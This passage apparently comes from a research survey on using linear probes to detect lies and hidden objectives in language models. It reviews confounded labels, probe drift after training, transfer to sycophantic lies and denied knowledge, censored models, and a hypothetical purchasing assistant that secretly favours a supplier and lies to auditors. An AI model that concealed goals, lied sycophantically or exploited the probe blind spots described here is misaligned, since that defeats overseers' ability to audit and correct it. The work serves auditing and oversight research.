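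To address the first limit, Jayabahu made the model infer the bit by comparing the lengths of two queues under a stated rule. In a Gemma-2-9B instructed to deceive rivals, a probe fitted on both kinds of trial stayed at chance through layer 16 and reached 1.000 by layer 24. When the bit was stated, it was readable by layer 4. The delay is evidence against simple copying. But this model lied on only 54.5% of rival trials, and three attempts to train a reliable deceiver on the inferred bit failed.

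### Partial agreement between labels

The instructed pairs that Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues used for their deception probe have a milder form of the problem. The label records whether the prompt asked for deception, while an auditor wants to know whether the model lied. Suppose equal numbers of trials carry each instruction, and the deceptive one always calls for a lie. If the model lies at rate $d_h$ under the honest instruction and $d_d$ under the deceptive one, the two labels agree on a share

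$$\gamma = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[(1-d_h) + d_d\big]$$

of trials. Llama-3.1-8B, playing Jayabahu's game, lied on 11.8% of trials under the honest instruction and 68.8% under the deceptive one, so the labels agreed on 78.5%. A perfectly obedient model brings the figure to 100%, and then no test on those trials can show which label the probe has learned.

Jayabahu also tested the version in which the researcher writes the reply. The inserted replies named no value, so none of them was a lie, yet a probe still classified prompts by the instruction they contained, with an AUROC between 0.66 and 0.95 on new trials with newly worded instructions. A good score on this task therefore does not prove that a probe detects lies.

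Rival labels also occur outside designed games. In *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding*, Lu (2026) asked four models questions about mathematics and films, then asked each model whether its own answer was correct. Models usually endorse their correct answers, but Lu collected exceptions in which the model rejected a correct answer or endorsed a wrong one. Lu fitted probe directions using only the correctness labels in one subject and tested them on the exceptions in the other. In all eight tests, the probes ranked the wrong but endorsed answers above the correct but rejected ones, with AUROCs for that order between 0.567 and 0.874. On these cases, the probes tracked the model's judgement of its answer instead of correctness. Lu kept only confident judgements on questions that the model sometimes answered correctly and sometimes wrongly, so the results don't show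 how often such conflicts arise in ordinary use.

### Refitted and frozen probes

A developer who suspects that training has taught a model to lie may want to compare truth-probe results from before and after training. The developer can fit a new probe on each version of the model or apply the original probe to both without refitting it, but the two methods can lead to opposite conclusions.

Jayabahu showed this without changing the model. Llama-3.1-8B played the game under 15 different wordings of the instruction to deceive rivals. A probe fitted on ally trials under one wording, then frozen, scored between 0.875 and 1.000 for truth on rival trials under the other 14. Probes refitted for each wording scored between 0.080 and 1.000. In the most extreme case, both probes classified held-out ally trials perfectly, but on the same rival trials the refitted probe scored 0.080 and the frozen one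 0.986. If the wordings had been checkpoints from a training run, the refitted scores alone would have made it look as if the model had begun to invert the truth.

A refitted probe sometimes does better than a frozen one. Jayabahu fitted a direction on both kinds of trial with a stated bit, then applied it to the task with an inferred bit. Its score fell as low as 0.282, while probes refitted to the new task reached 1.000.

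Ordinary updates to a model can also make a frozen probe less accurate. Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, tested probes for properties such as harmful requests and personal data in two models. Storing the model's weights at lower precision reduced a frozen probe's AUROC by 0.05 or more in only 1.9% of cases. Fine-tuning with LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights, did so in about 43%. Retraining the probes recovered a median of 98% of the lost AUROC in the cases Duan checked, so most of the information was still present but its direction had changed.

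Repairing the old probe may not require new labels. Duan ran the old and new models on the same unlabelled prompts and fitted a map from the new activations back to the old ones. In a targeted test, this repaired all 111 outdated probes that needed it, where a repair meant recovering half the lost AUROC or getting back above 0.70. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) reports a similar repair in all nine of its cases, and found that rotation of the activations accounted for only about half of the drift.

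Sometimes the frozen and refitted probes both lose accuracy. In *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training*, Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model with reinforcement learning on code and used probes to read which item the prompt had paired with a given name. Accuracy fell from 0.864 to 0.714 for the frozen probe and to 0.792 for the refitted one. They caution that the gap between the two probes does not show whether the information moved or disappeared.

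A developer should therefore report both scores, and test both probes on cases where truth and its rivals disagree. The four possible outcomes leave different explanations open:

| Frozen probe | Refitted probe | Explanations to consider |
|---|---|---|
| Stays high | Stays high | The information is still readable along the old direction |
| Falls | Stays high | The representation has moved, or the new probe has found another feature that tracks the label |
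| Stays high | Falls | The refitted probe has settled on a rival label |
| Falls | Falls | The information is gone, or both probes track a rival label that no longer agrees with the truth |

A probe's direction can depend heavily on the prompts used to fit it. *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (2026) compared directions meant to separate test situations from real use. It measured their similarity by cosine, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. Two directions fitted on different items inside the same prompt text had a cosine of 0.9995. When the surrounding text differed, the cosine was 0.3749, an angle of about 68 degrees. Repeating a fit on new items without changing the surrounding text can therefore make a direction look far more stable than it is.

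### Probes trained on arbitrary labels

The random-label baseline guards against a different problem, a probe that memorises its training data. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) trained probes to read parts of speech from ELMo, an early language model. For comparison, they also trained probes to predict random tags. Each word in the vocabulary kept the same tag in every sentence, so one word might always count as a noun and another as an adverb. A probe can learn these tags only by memorising each word's tag. They call this a control task, and they define selectivity as a probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

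A linear probe scored 97.2% on real parts of speech and 71.2% on random tags, a selectivity of 26.0 points. A small neural network scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of 4.5 points. The network's slightly higher accuracy on the real task may simply reflect a greater capacity to memorise.

The control can also change which layer looks best. Linear probes were slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but more selective on the second (31.4 points against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that word identity is easier to read from the first layer, which helps a probe memorise labels.

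The random labels have to match whatever shortcut the probe might take. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) argues that giving each word one fixed random tag creates a rather trivial task that rewards pure memorisation and is quite unlike natural language. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) adapts random labels to a different shortcut. Its probes predict whether a hidden state from a model's written reasoning will lead to a successful patch. Earlier states succeed more often, so a probe could do well by recognising position alone. One control therefore gives all the states at a position the same random label. Another shuffles the real labels among states at the same position, and all 50 main probes beat this second control.

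Control tasks would not have exposed the ambiguity in Jayabahu's game, because the prescribed answer is a real property of each trial and is as easy to learn as the true bit. On ally trials, the two have the same labels. A probe that does better on the real labels than on random ones has found some regularity, but it may not be the intended one.

### Sensitivity to irrelevant features

Even when labels disagree on many examples, a probe can mix two properties without losing any accuracy. Klein (2026), in *Decodability Is Not Validity*, shows why with a short calculation. Let $T$ be 1 if a restaurant review praises the service and 0 if it criticises it, and let $N$ record the same for the food. Compare the scores

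$$s_1 = T, \qquad s_2 = T + \alpha N, \qquad 0 < \alpha < 1$$

With $\alpha$ = 0.5, $s_2$ is 1 or 1.5 for every review that praises the service and 0 or 0.5 for every review that criticises it. Both scores have an AUROC of 1 for service. But reversing only the opinion of the food changes $s_2$ by 0.5, half as much as reversing the opinion of the service.

Klein measured this shift on real reviews with probes for two models, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B. In the training data, opinions of food and service agreed 90% of the time. For the Qwen probes statistically tied for best accuracy, editing only the food opinion moved the service score by 54% to 83% of the distance between the two service classes. Scores from probes that distinguished surgeons from nurses in short biographies moved by 9% to 42% when only the person's gender changed. To check the effect of editing itself, Klein also replaced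 neutral words with synonyms, which typically moved scores by 1% to 6%.

Most of this sensitivity came from the training data. The first person is almost equally common in positive and negative product reviews, but probes became sensitive to it when Klein selected training reviews in which it correlated with negative sentiment. When Klein balanced the training data, the average shift stayed within 8% for the biographies and product reviews but still reached 28% for some service probes. Correlated group labels cause the same problem in research on social bias.

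Developers can look for the problem without editing any text. Klein scored probes only on examples where the two labels disagree, such as male nurses and female surgeons. Choosing the Qwen biography probe by this score instead of overall accuracy reduced its sensitivity to gender from 22% to 13% and lowered its AUROC by 0.001. When the candidates included probes fitted after removing the gender directions from the activations, sensitivity fell to 3%. But the test covers only features that someone has named, and a probe that used only gender, with the sign reversed, would get a perfect score. Klein also relied on two language models to judge whether most edits had changed only the intended feature.

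### Listing the rival labels

Researchers should look for correlates before fitting the probe, so that they can include training cases where each rival label disagrees with the intended one. *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (2026) does this for probes meant to detect whether a model recognises a test. In the usual training data, tests have rigid benchmark formats and real requests look like casual chat. Adding casual tests and real requests in benchmark format covers all four combinations of purpose and format.

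von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, named three rivals to truth: how likely the model finds a statement, whether the persona it is playing believes it, and whether it complies with an instruction. They built a test set for each in which truth and the rival point in opposite directions. For compliance, the model has to add 7 and 6 and put the result in square brackets, and the probe compares a correct answer in the wrong brackets with a wrong answer in the right ones. Each of eight earlier probes failed at least one of the three tests. A simple linear probe passed all three after von Klinski and colleagues added answers that conflict with instructions to its training data.

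Consider how this would work for a hidden objective. Suppose a company's purchasing assistant secretly favours a supplier called Norvik, and an auditor has trained a copy of the model with this goal in order to build a probe. A first dataset might contrast biased recommendations of Norvik with tenders in which Norvik plays no part. The probe could then score perfectly by detecting the name. The auditor needs cases like these:

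| Case | Text names Norvik | Model recommends Norvik | Goal shapes the output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Norvik's bid is worse, but the model recommends it | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Norvik's bid is the best, and the model recommends it | Yes | Yes | No |
| The buyer insists on Norvik, and the model complies | Yes | Yes | No |
| A competitor lists Norvik as a former client and wins | Yes | No | No |
| The model drafts requirements that only Norvik can meet, without naming it | No | No | Yes |

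To fill in the last column for a recommendation, the auditor can swap the suppliers' names and see whether the recommendation follows the name or the bid. For the drafted requirements, they can compare the text with what the model wrote before it acquired the goal. The data should also include ordinary mistakes in favour of other suppliers, or the probe may learn to detect bad advice instead of the goal.

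A probe trained to distinguish the copy's activations from the original model's could detect any side effect of the extra training, because the label "has the goal" would coincide with "has been through the extra training". A third model, given the same amount of training on harmless purchasing data, would help separate the goal from those side effects.

The number of examples an auditor needs depends on how often the two labels disagree. Jayabahu suggests finding at least 25 disagreements before testing. If "recommends Norvik" matches "goal shapes the output" on 95% of trials, the auditor needs about 500 trials to find 25 exceptions, and at 99% about 2,500. If the labels never disagree in the available data, collecting more of the same data won't help, and the auditor has to construct trials where they do.

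## How far truth probes carry over to other kinds of lie

An auditor who suspects that a model is concealing a goal has no labelled examples of the lies it would tell to hide that goal. They have to train a probe on other lies, or on plain true and false statements, and hope that it also works on the lies they are looking for. Researchers test how often it does by training a probe on one kind of lie and scoring it on another.

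### Five kinds of truth and two kinds of lie

In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) tested how well truth probes transfer between five types of truth, mainly in Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. The types were definitional ("A triangle has three sides"), empirical, logical, fictional ("Frodo carried the One Ring to Mordor") and ethical. They then added two kinds of lie.

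For sycophantic lies, the researchers asked the model multiple-choice questions in science and mathematics to learn its own answers. They then repeated the questions with a message from a user who claimed expertise and named an answer. They counted a reply as a lie if the model dropped its own answer for the user's. In the honest comparison, the user named the answer that the model had already given. The model agrees with the user in both cases, so a probe can't tell lies from honest replies just by detecting agreement. Bajwa and Poesio left that possibility open for their sycophancy probes.

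For expectation-inverted lies, Ying and colleagues prompted the model to play a dishonest person making statements about the world. They labelled the false statements honest and the true ones lies, because the user expects falsehoods in this setting.

Every probe scored an AUROC above 0.95 on its own kind of data. Probes trained on any of the five truth types also worked well on the other four, but scored only about 0.55, barely better than guessing, on sycophantic and expectation-inverted lies. A probe trained on expectation-inverted lies scored about 0.28 on the five truth types, well below chance. The labels may explain much of this, since a probe that learned to detect literal truth from data in which true statements count as lies would rank ordinary statements backwards.

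A probe trained on all the kinds of lie together did about as well on each as the best individual probe. It can't be detecting literal truth alone, because truth has to lower the lie score for ordinary statements and raise it for expectation-inverted ones. Adding a signal for the prompt wouldn't help, since every expectation-inverted example has the same prompt. The joint probe must also detect something else, such as whether a statement fits what the user asked for.

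Ying and colleagues conclude that a model has some truth directions that work for every kind of statement, some that work for several kinds and some that work for only one. They trained a probe on all the kinds, removed its direction from the activations, trained another probe on what was left, and repeated this. They found five general directions at right angles to one another. The first direction's accuracy ranged from 0.85 on logical statements to 1.00 on lies about insider trading. After removing the general directions, they could still fit others that worked well for one kind of statement and were close to chance on the rest.

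### Predicting transfer from the angle between probes

If two probes point the same way, one should work on the other's data. Cosine similarity, the usual measure of agreement, predicted this transfer poorly because it weights every dimension equally. Activations in this model have 8,192 dimensions, but the data effectively varied in fewer than 200. Two probes can differ greatly in the remaining dimensions and still rank all the examples the same way.

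Ying and colleagues therefore weighted the cosine by $\Sigma$, the covariance of all the test activations, true and false together:

$$\cos_\Sigma(w_A, w_B) = \frac{w_A^\top \Sigma\, w_B}{\sqrt{w_A^\top \Sigma\, w_A}\,\sqrt{w_B^\top \Sigma\, w_B}}$$

$w_A$ is the probe that has to transfer, and $w_B$ is a probe trained on the target data. Suppose activations have two uncorrelated components, the first with a variance of 100 and the second with a variance of 1. For probes $w_A$ = (1, 2) and $w_B$ = (1, −2), the plain cosine is (1 − 4)/5 = −0.6, which suggests that they rank examples differently. The weighted cosine is (100 − 4)/(100 + 4) = 0.92. The probes rank examples almost identically because their weights differ only on the second component, which hardly varies.

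Across pairs of datasets, a straight line based on the weighted cosine accounted for 98% of the variation in transfer AUROC (R² = 0.98), compared with 56% for the plain cosine. A follow-up by Ying, Hase and Kriegeskorte (2026), *Comparing Linear Probes with Mahalanobis Cosine Similarity*, found R² values above 0.93 in other layers, two smaller models, and tasks such as classifying gender. It also explains why the line is so straight. Let $s$ be the gap between the average scores that $w_A$ gives the two classes, divided by the spread within a class. If the classes are equally large, the scores in each follow a bell curve, and some probe separates the target data almost perfectly, then

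$$\text{AUROC} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{s}{\sqrt{2}}\right), \qquad \cos_\Sigma \approx \frac{s}{\sqrt{4+s^2}}$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. At $s$ = 1 the cosine is 0.45 and the AUROC 0.76, and at $s$ = 2 they are 0.71 and 0.92. Both curves flatten as $s$ grows, so plotting one against the other gives nearly a straight line. The fit is looser when $w_B$ is a difference of means (R² = 0.79).

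The derivation also shows why the weighted cosine is less useful to an auditor than its R² suggests. The cosine and the AUROC both depend on how well $w_A$ separates the target lies, so one is nearly a restatement of the other. Computing the cosine also requires $w_B$, which has to be fitted on labelled lies of the target kind, and an auditor who had those could measure the AUROC directly. An auditor can use the method to explain past failures of transfer, but not to predict how a probe will do on a kind of lie for which there are no labelled examples.

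### Post-training and steering

Truth probes may carry over less well to sycophantic lies partly because of post-training, which turns a base model, which only continues text, into a chat assistant. Ying and colleagues trained probes on the four truth types other than ethical and tested them on sycophantic lies. The probes scored 0.74 in the base versions of both Llama-70B and Llama-8B, but 0.62 in the 70B chat version and 0.59 in the 8B chat version. The probe directions for sycophancy and for truth were also more alike in the base models. In two Qwen models, the difference between base and chat versions appeared only with a stronger penalty on large probe weights.

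Ying and colleagues suggest that this shift in the representation may explain why chat models are more sycophantic than base models, but they did not test whether it causes the behaviour. Even in the base models, 0.74 is a weak score, so post-training can't account for the whole failure.

They also tested whether the directions affect what a model says. In Llama-8B, they added a direction at layer 15 and measured how strongly the model preferred the correct answer to a factual question over a wrong answer of the same type, such as another person's name. Directions specific to one kind of statement raised the difference in log-probability by 0.05 on average, which improves the odds of the correct answer by about 5%. The general direction lowered the difference by 0.07.

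The choice of test may explain part of this result, because the questions were all factual while the general direction also reflects sycophancy. The direction specific to sycophancy did even more harm than the general one. Another explanation, from Ying and colleagues, is that the general direction is a sum of specific ones. If so, a probe could detect the sum even though the model uses only its parts, and the general direction would be good for monitoring but not for changing behaviour.

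### Denied knowledge in Liars' Bench

Liars' Bench (Kretschmar and colleagues, 2025) contains 72,863 lies and honest replies from four open models. A statement counts as a lie if it contradicts what the model consistently says when it has no reason to lie. The benchmark's main probe is trained on instructed pairs like those Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues used for their deception probe. *The Geometry of Lies* (Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues, 2026) compared this probe with several alternatives on Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct.

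The table shows AUROCs for five of the seven datasets. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) describes the last dataset as one in which the model denies knowing the answer to a question from a user who has stated a harmful intent.

| Kind of lie | Instructed-pairs probe, layer 20 | Same recipe, layer 40 | Persona direction, layer 40 | Knowledge direction, layer 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
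| Contradicts the model's own description of itself | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.91 | 0.64 |
| Follows an instruction to deceive | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.91 |
| Conceals insider trading | 0.93 | 0.34 | 0.98 | 0.88 |
| Gives a different answer than under neutral conditions | 0.41 | 0.68 | 0.71 | 0.83 |
| Denies knowledge | 0.12 | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.87 |

The benchmark's probe scored 0.12 on denied knowledge, so it usually ranked the honest replies as more deceptive than the lies. Training the same kind of probe at layer 40 raised that score to 0.94 but lowered the score on insider trading from 0.93 to 0.34. Using a heat map from either dataset to choose a layer would therefore give the wrong layer for the other.

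Even the 0.94 is only slightly higher than the AUROC of 0.92 you get by checking whether a reply denies knowledge, without reading any activations. That check works well because 125 of the 139 lies deny knowledge, while most honest replies in the dataset claim to know the answer. The layer-40 probe also caught none of the 139 lies when Al Zami and colleagues set its threshold to flag 1% of the model's answers to ordinary instructions.

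Mahadik and Skapars proposed deriving a persona direction from role-play, which requires no labelled lies. The model answers the same questions in deceptive and honest roles, and the direction is the difference between its mean activations in the two groups. Al Zami and colleagues added four roles that deny knowledge they have, such as a witness who pretends to have amnesia, and six honest counterparts.

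In Llama, Mistral and Gemma, this direction transferred better on average than probes trained on a single dataset (0.916 against 0.732 in Llama). It did worse in Qwen (0.453 against 0.559), and getting Qwen to stay in role more often barely helped. The benefit of the new roles is uncertain, because adding randomly chosen roles to a random set sometimes produced equally large gains.

### Lies and honest denials in the same words

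To test whether the persona direction detects lying or just the words of a denial, Al Zami and colleagues kept only replies that read exactly "I do not know the answer." For Llama, this left 78 lies and 112 honest denials. They also scored 1,000 random directions on the same replies. They call the middle 95% of these scores the random band, and only a direction that scores above it does better than chance.

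The top of the band was 0.733, far above the 0.5 that guessing gives on average. The lies and honest denials follow different questions, so their activations differ in many ways unrelated to honesty, and a random direction can pick up some of these differences. The persona direction scored 0.721, inside the band. No persona direction scored above the band in Qwen either, but one did in Mistral.

The same team then built a direction for knowledge. Claude Opus wrote 60 questions that the model could answer and 60 that nobody could, about unrecorded private details of real places. After every question, the team inserted the same scripted reply, in which the model denied knowing the answer. The knowledge direction is the difference between the model's mean activations on the denials after the two kinds of question. A denial is false if the model knows the answer, so this direction should separate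 lies from honest denials even though the model wrote none of the denials itself.

It scored above the random band in Llama (0.793 against 0.733) and Mistral (0.840 against 0.755), and narrowly above it in Qwen (0.602 against 0.584). In Gemma it scored within the band, but only 34 lies were available. The layer-40 probe trained on instructed pairs scored 0.779 on Llama's identical denials, not significantly different from the knowledge direction's score.

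Even when every reply has the same wording, the questions can help reveal which replies are false. EleutherAI, a research group that entered a lie-detection competition in July 2026, showed this by pairing 120 trivia questions with the same denial. Gemma 3 27B had answered half of the questions correctly in all five attempts and the other half wrongly every time. Three other language models, given only the text, separated the false denials from the honest ones with AUROCs between 0.66 and 0.76. Whether a smaller model, Qwen 3.5 9B, could answer the question itself was a better predictor, with an AUROC of about 0.82. Models tend to answer the same questions correctly because they are trained on much the same text.

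The knowledge direction may therefore track how familiar a question looks. In Al Zami and colleagues' training questions, a simple text classifier could distinguish answerable from unanswerable questions 95% of the time. Even a direction that did track knowledge would detect lies only when a model denies knowing the answer, because the same signal is present when the model knows the answer and gives it honestly.

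Two of the benchmark's datasets come from models that its creators fine-tuned to lie. One of these models, Gender-Secret, knows the user's gender and denies it. In the Llama version, the knowledge direction scored 0.861, just above a random band that reached 0.824. The score was only 0.629 when the original Llama read the same conversations, so the text alone did not explain the result. In the Mistral version, the direction scored 0.440, well inside the band. Results from models fine-tuned to answer falsely when a trigger appears did not support the direction either. In some cases the original model's activations already separated the lies, which means the text of the conversations was enough to identify them.

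Al Zami and colleagues also found low detection rates despite high average scores. When they set thresholds to flag 1% of each dataset's own honest answers, all six detectors they tested this way caught less than half of the lies in every model.

### Role-play and the meaning of a lie

When a model plays a role, it is unclear whose beliefs an answer must contradict to count as a lie. Von Klinski and colleagues counted an answer as a lie if it contradicted what the model says as its default helpful assistant, even if it fitted the role. They collected 8,916 answers from three models, half of them given in 15 roles that reject established facts, such as a flat-earther, a medieval physician and a Party member from *Nineteen Eighty-Four*.

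On Llama-3.3-70B, most earlier probes looked good at first, with AUROCs between 0.86 and 0.94. But every false answer followed a role prompt and every true one followed the default prompt, so a probe could have succeeded by detecting the prompt. The researchers then placed both answers after the same role prompt. This changed the scores as follows:

| Training data of the probe | Separate prompts | Same role prompt |
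|---|---|---|
| Instructed pairs (Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues) | 0.862 | 0.438 |
| The model's reply when asked whether it lied | 0.901 | 0.328 |
| True and false statements in a chat format | 0.899 | 0.885 |
| The same, plus answers that conflict with an instruction | 0.980 | 0.976 |

Two probes built to detect deception fell below chance, while a probe trained on plain facts was almost unaffected. The last row shows the probe that passed all three of the team's tests for rival labels. It scored 0.900 or above in all three models, though the fictional roles remained the hardest. But passing those tests does not guarantee success. In Gemma 4, the probe that reads the model's reply about whether it lied was also nearly perfect on all three tests, yet it scored 0.171 when both answers followed the same role prompt, so some other confound must be affecting it.

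These labels conflict with those for the expectation-inverted lies. When a prompt asks for falsehoods and the model complies, Ying and colleagues label the reply honest, while von Klinski and colleagues label it a lie. A probe that matches one set of labels on such prompts must therefore contradict the other, so some reported failures of transfer result from different definitions of a lie.

Neither rule requires an intention to mislead. EleutherAI points to a Liars' Bench example in which the model writes that Ankara is in Turkey, announces that it will now give a deceptive answer, and then writes that the city is in Luxembourg. The benchmark counts the reply as a lie, although no reader would be fooled. An auditor searching for a concealed goal is concerned with lies that are meant to be believed.

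### Censored models

All the lies so far came from researchers' prompts or fine-tuning. In *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*, Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026) instead studied Chinese models, whose developers train them to withhold facts about subjects such as the Tiananmen Square protests and Falun Gong. Two Qwen3 models often gave false answers on these subjects but sometimes gave true ones, so they knew at least some of the facts. After fine-tuning on unrelated examples of honesty, the smaller model revealed 73% of the relevant facts over ten attempts, up from 26%.

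The researchers trained probes on instructed pairs about ordinary facts and tested them on answers to 90 censored questions. They compared the probes with a simpler method, in which the censored model judged each answer as if another model had written it. Balanced accuracy in the table is the average of the share of false answers flagged and the share of true answers passed.

| Model | Detector | False answers flagged | True answers flagged | Balanced accuracy |
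|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | Probe | 85.7% | 43.0% | 71.3% |
| Qwen3-32B | Model judging its own answers | 80.9% | 8.3% | 86.3% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking | Probe | 68.7% | 3.2% | 82.7% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking | Model judging its own answers | 95.5% | 29.0% | 83.2% |

The probes transferred to some extent, which is encouraging because their training data contained neither politics nor censorship. But the larger model's probe flagged 43% of truthful answers, so an auditor who relied on it would often mistake truthful answers for lies. The probe may have been responding to the sensitive topic as well as to falsehood.

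The researchers also chose the wording of the training instructions from ten versions, partly by testing them on ten other censored questions. The chosen probes scored only about 0.55 on those questions and no more than 0.61 on TruthfulQA, which makes the better final results hard to explain, although the final test did exclude answers whose truthfulness was ambiguous. A faulty implementation is unlikely because the same code reproduced Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' result on Llama.

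Developers intend censorship, unlike a hidden objective, and the censored model does little to conceal it. When a model can recognise its own false answers this well, asking it directly may detect them better than a probe. A model that was protecting a goal might not answer honestly.

### One direction or several

These results could mean that a model has a general representation of lying, which a probe trained on narrow data fails to isolate. They could also mean that the model represents different lies in different ways, so that a broad probe amounts to several probes added together.

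Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, argue for using several probes instead of one. They trained probes on Gemma 2 9B with many versions of the instruction to deceive, including one for each of 16 types of deception, such as bluffing, concealment and telling half-truths. Across 2,000 probes, the choice of instruction explained 70.6% of the variation in performance, while the choice among three layers explained only 2.7%. The standard instruction gave an average AUROC of 0.689 across ten datasets. The best single alternative raised this by 0.032, and choosing the best of the 16 type-specific instructions for each dataset raised it by 0.108.

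The larger gain is an upper limit, because the researchers picked each winner after seeing its score. In a fairer test, they wrote new scenarios for each type of deception. The probe trained for that type beat the standard one in 12 of 16 cases but ranked in the top three in only 8. The scores of six of the probes, including those for evasion, forgery and white lies, were also closely correlated, with an average of 0.85. Natarajan and colleagues accept that these probes may partly detect a shared signal of deceptive intent.

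The joint probe's success in Ying and colleagues' study is the main evidence for a general direction, but it is inconclusive because the probe was trained on examples of every kind of lie it was tested on. In a space of 8,192 dimensions, a linear probe could succeed by adding together a separate direction for each kind, as their explanation of the steering result implies. A general direction should also work on a kind of lie left out of training.

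Al Zami and colleagues tested how well probes carry over between six datasets in Llama. Probes trained on one dataset averaged 0.732 on the others, while probes trained on five and tested on the sixth averaged 0.850, or 0.915 with denied knowledge left out. These lies therefore share something that broader training helps probes find, but the probes largely miss denied knowledge. More variety doesn't always help. When the team built persona directions from ten families of role-play questions, pooling all ten did worse than using the best single family (0.881 against 0.911).

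A failure at one layer is also weak evidence that a general direction doesn't exist. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) trained probes on simple statements about cities in Llama-3.1-8B and tested them on the same kind of statement with "not" added. In layers 4 to 10, the probes were nearly perfect on the simple statements, but their AUROC on the negated ones was close to 0, meaning they almost always scored false statements as more likely to be true than true ones. In the middle layers, the same kind of probe worked on both. Truth directions for arithmetic and for statements that required counting appeared in later layers and changed more from layer to layer.

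On balance, the evidence suggests that many lies share a signal that broad training can recover, but that some kinds, above all sycophancy and denied knowledge, depend on other features that a probe has to learn separately. It is still unclear whether the shared signal is one representation that the model uses or a sum that only the probe computes.

An auditor would search differently under the two readings. If a general direction exists, the auditor should train on as many kinds of lie as possible, leaving out each kind in turn to estimate how well the probe will work on a new one. If there are only specific directions, the auditor has to guess how the model would protect its goal and train a probe for that, as Natarajan and colleagues recommend. The auditor would also need a separate probe for each kind of lie, and a clean result from one probe would not be evidence that the other kinds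 are absent. Under either reading, a low score on a new kind of lie is poor evidence of honesty. After the competition, EleutherAI tested five fixed linear probes on a wide range of datasets, and every probe ranked lies below honest replies on at least one dataset.

The purchasing assistant that secretly favours Norvik would be lying about itself if it told an auditor that it had no preferred supplier, and checking facts about the world wouldn't expose that lie. The closest cases tested so far are denied knowledge and Gender-Secret, where probes gave their least consistent results. An auditor could test a closer case by training copies of the model to deny various harmless preferences, fitting a probe to all but one of them, and testing it on the one left out. This would only work if the copies really had the preferences they deny.

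## Causal tests by removing, swapping and adding activations

A probe that scores well on every kind of lie may still detect information that the model never uses. To test whether the model uses it, researchers change the activations by ablation, patching or steering, and each method supports a different conclusion.

### What each intervention can show

Write $h$ for an activation and $v$ for a direction of length 1. The product $v^\top h$ is the activation's position along that direction. Ablation subtracts this part and leaves the rest alone:

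$$h \leftarrow h - (v^\top h)\,v$$

If the model's answers change, they depended on something along $v$, at least for the prompts tested. If they stay the same, the model may not use $v$, or it may also store the same information elsewhere.

Patching, as in the experiment with the Chicago and Toronto sentences, copies an activation from a source run into a base run, either whole or along one direction only:

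$$h_{\text{base}} \leftarrow h_{\text{source}} \qquad \text{or} \qquad h_{\text{base}} \leftarrow h_{\text{base}} + \big(v^\top h_{\text{source}} - v^\top h_{\text{base}}\big)\,v$$

If the swap moves the answer towards the source input's answer, that location in the model carries some of the difference between the two inputs to the output. This test can't detect anything the inputs share.

Steering adds a multiple of the direction:

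$$h \leftarrow h + \alpha v$$

Adding a multiple of a direction $v$ to the activations tests sufficiency in a context, meaning whether the edit is enough to produce the behaviour, given the prompt and everything else the model is computing. In *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models*, researchers used the prompt "Paris is part of" and, at every layer, subtracted a direction for belonging to France and added one for belonging to Germany. In Llama 3.1 8B, edits like this made the new answer more probable than the old one in 56% of cases on average, compared with 0.14% for random directions of the same length. The directions can clearly control the answer, but a strong enough edit might also work through a route that the model doesn't use when it answers the question by itself.

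### A perfect probe on an unused copy

Suppose an activation consists of two numbers, $a$ and $b$, and both are 1 for true statements and −1 for false ones. The rest of the model computes $3b$, answers "True" if the result is positive and "False" if it is negative, and ignores $a$. A probe on $a$ alone has an AUROC of 1. Here is what happens to a true statement under several interventions:

| Intervention | $(a, b)$ | Output score $3b$ |
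|---|---|---|
| None | (1, 1) | 3 |
| Remove $a$ | (0, 1) | 3 |
| Replace $a$ with its value from a false statement | (−1, 1) | 3 |
| Remove $b$ | (1, 0) | 0 |
| Replace $b$ with its value from a false statement | (1, −1) | −3 |
| Remove the difference-of-means direction | (0, 0) | 0 |

Removing or replacing $a$ has no effect, although the probe on $a$ is perfectly accurate. The difference of means points equally along $a$ and $b$, so removing that direction wipes out the score. A researcher who tested only the difference of means would correctly conclude that the output depends on it, but would not learn that the half along $a$ has no effect.

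A score of 0 also doesn't mean "False", because the model no longer has the evidence and its answer depends on its default.

### Splitting a truth probe into features

Nobody knows in advance which parts of a real probe's direction are idle. Tiwari and colleagues looked for them with a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a network that rewrites an activation as a sum of a few features from a large learned dictionary. If $f_i$ is the strength of feature $i$ and $d_i$ its direction, then $h \approx \sum_i f_i d_i$, and removing a set of features $S$ gives

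$$\tilde{h} = h - \sum_{i \in S} f_i\, d_i$$

The researchers used a dictionary of 16,384 features at layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B-Instruct. The model judged factual statements after an instruction to answer incorrectly. The researchers ranked the features by how closely each one's direction matched the probe's weights, and again by how much a small change in each feature altered the gap between the model's scores for "True" and "False". The top 100 features on the two lists had 12 in common. That is far more than the 0.6 expected by chance, but most of the features that best matched the probe were not among those to which the output was most sensitive.

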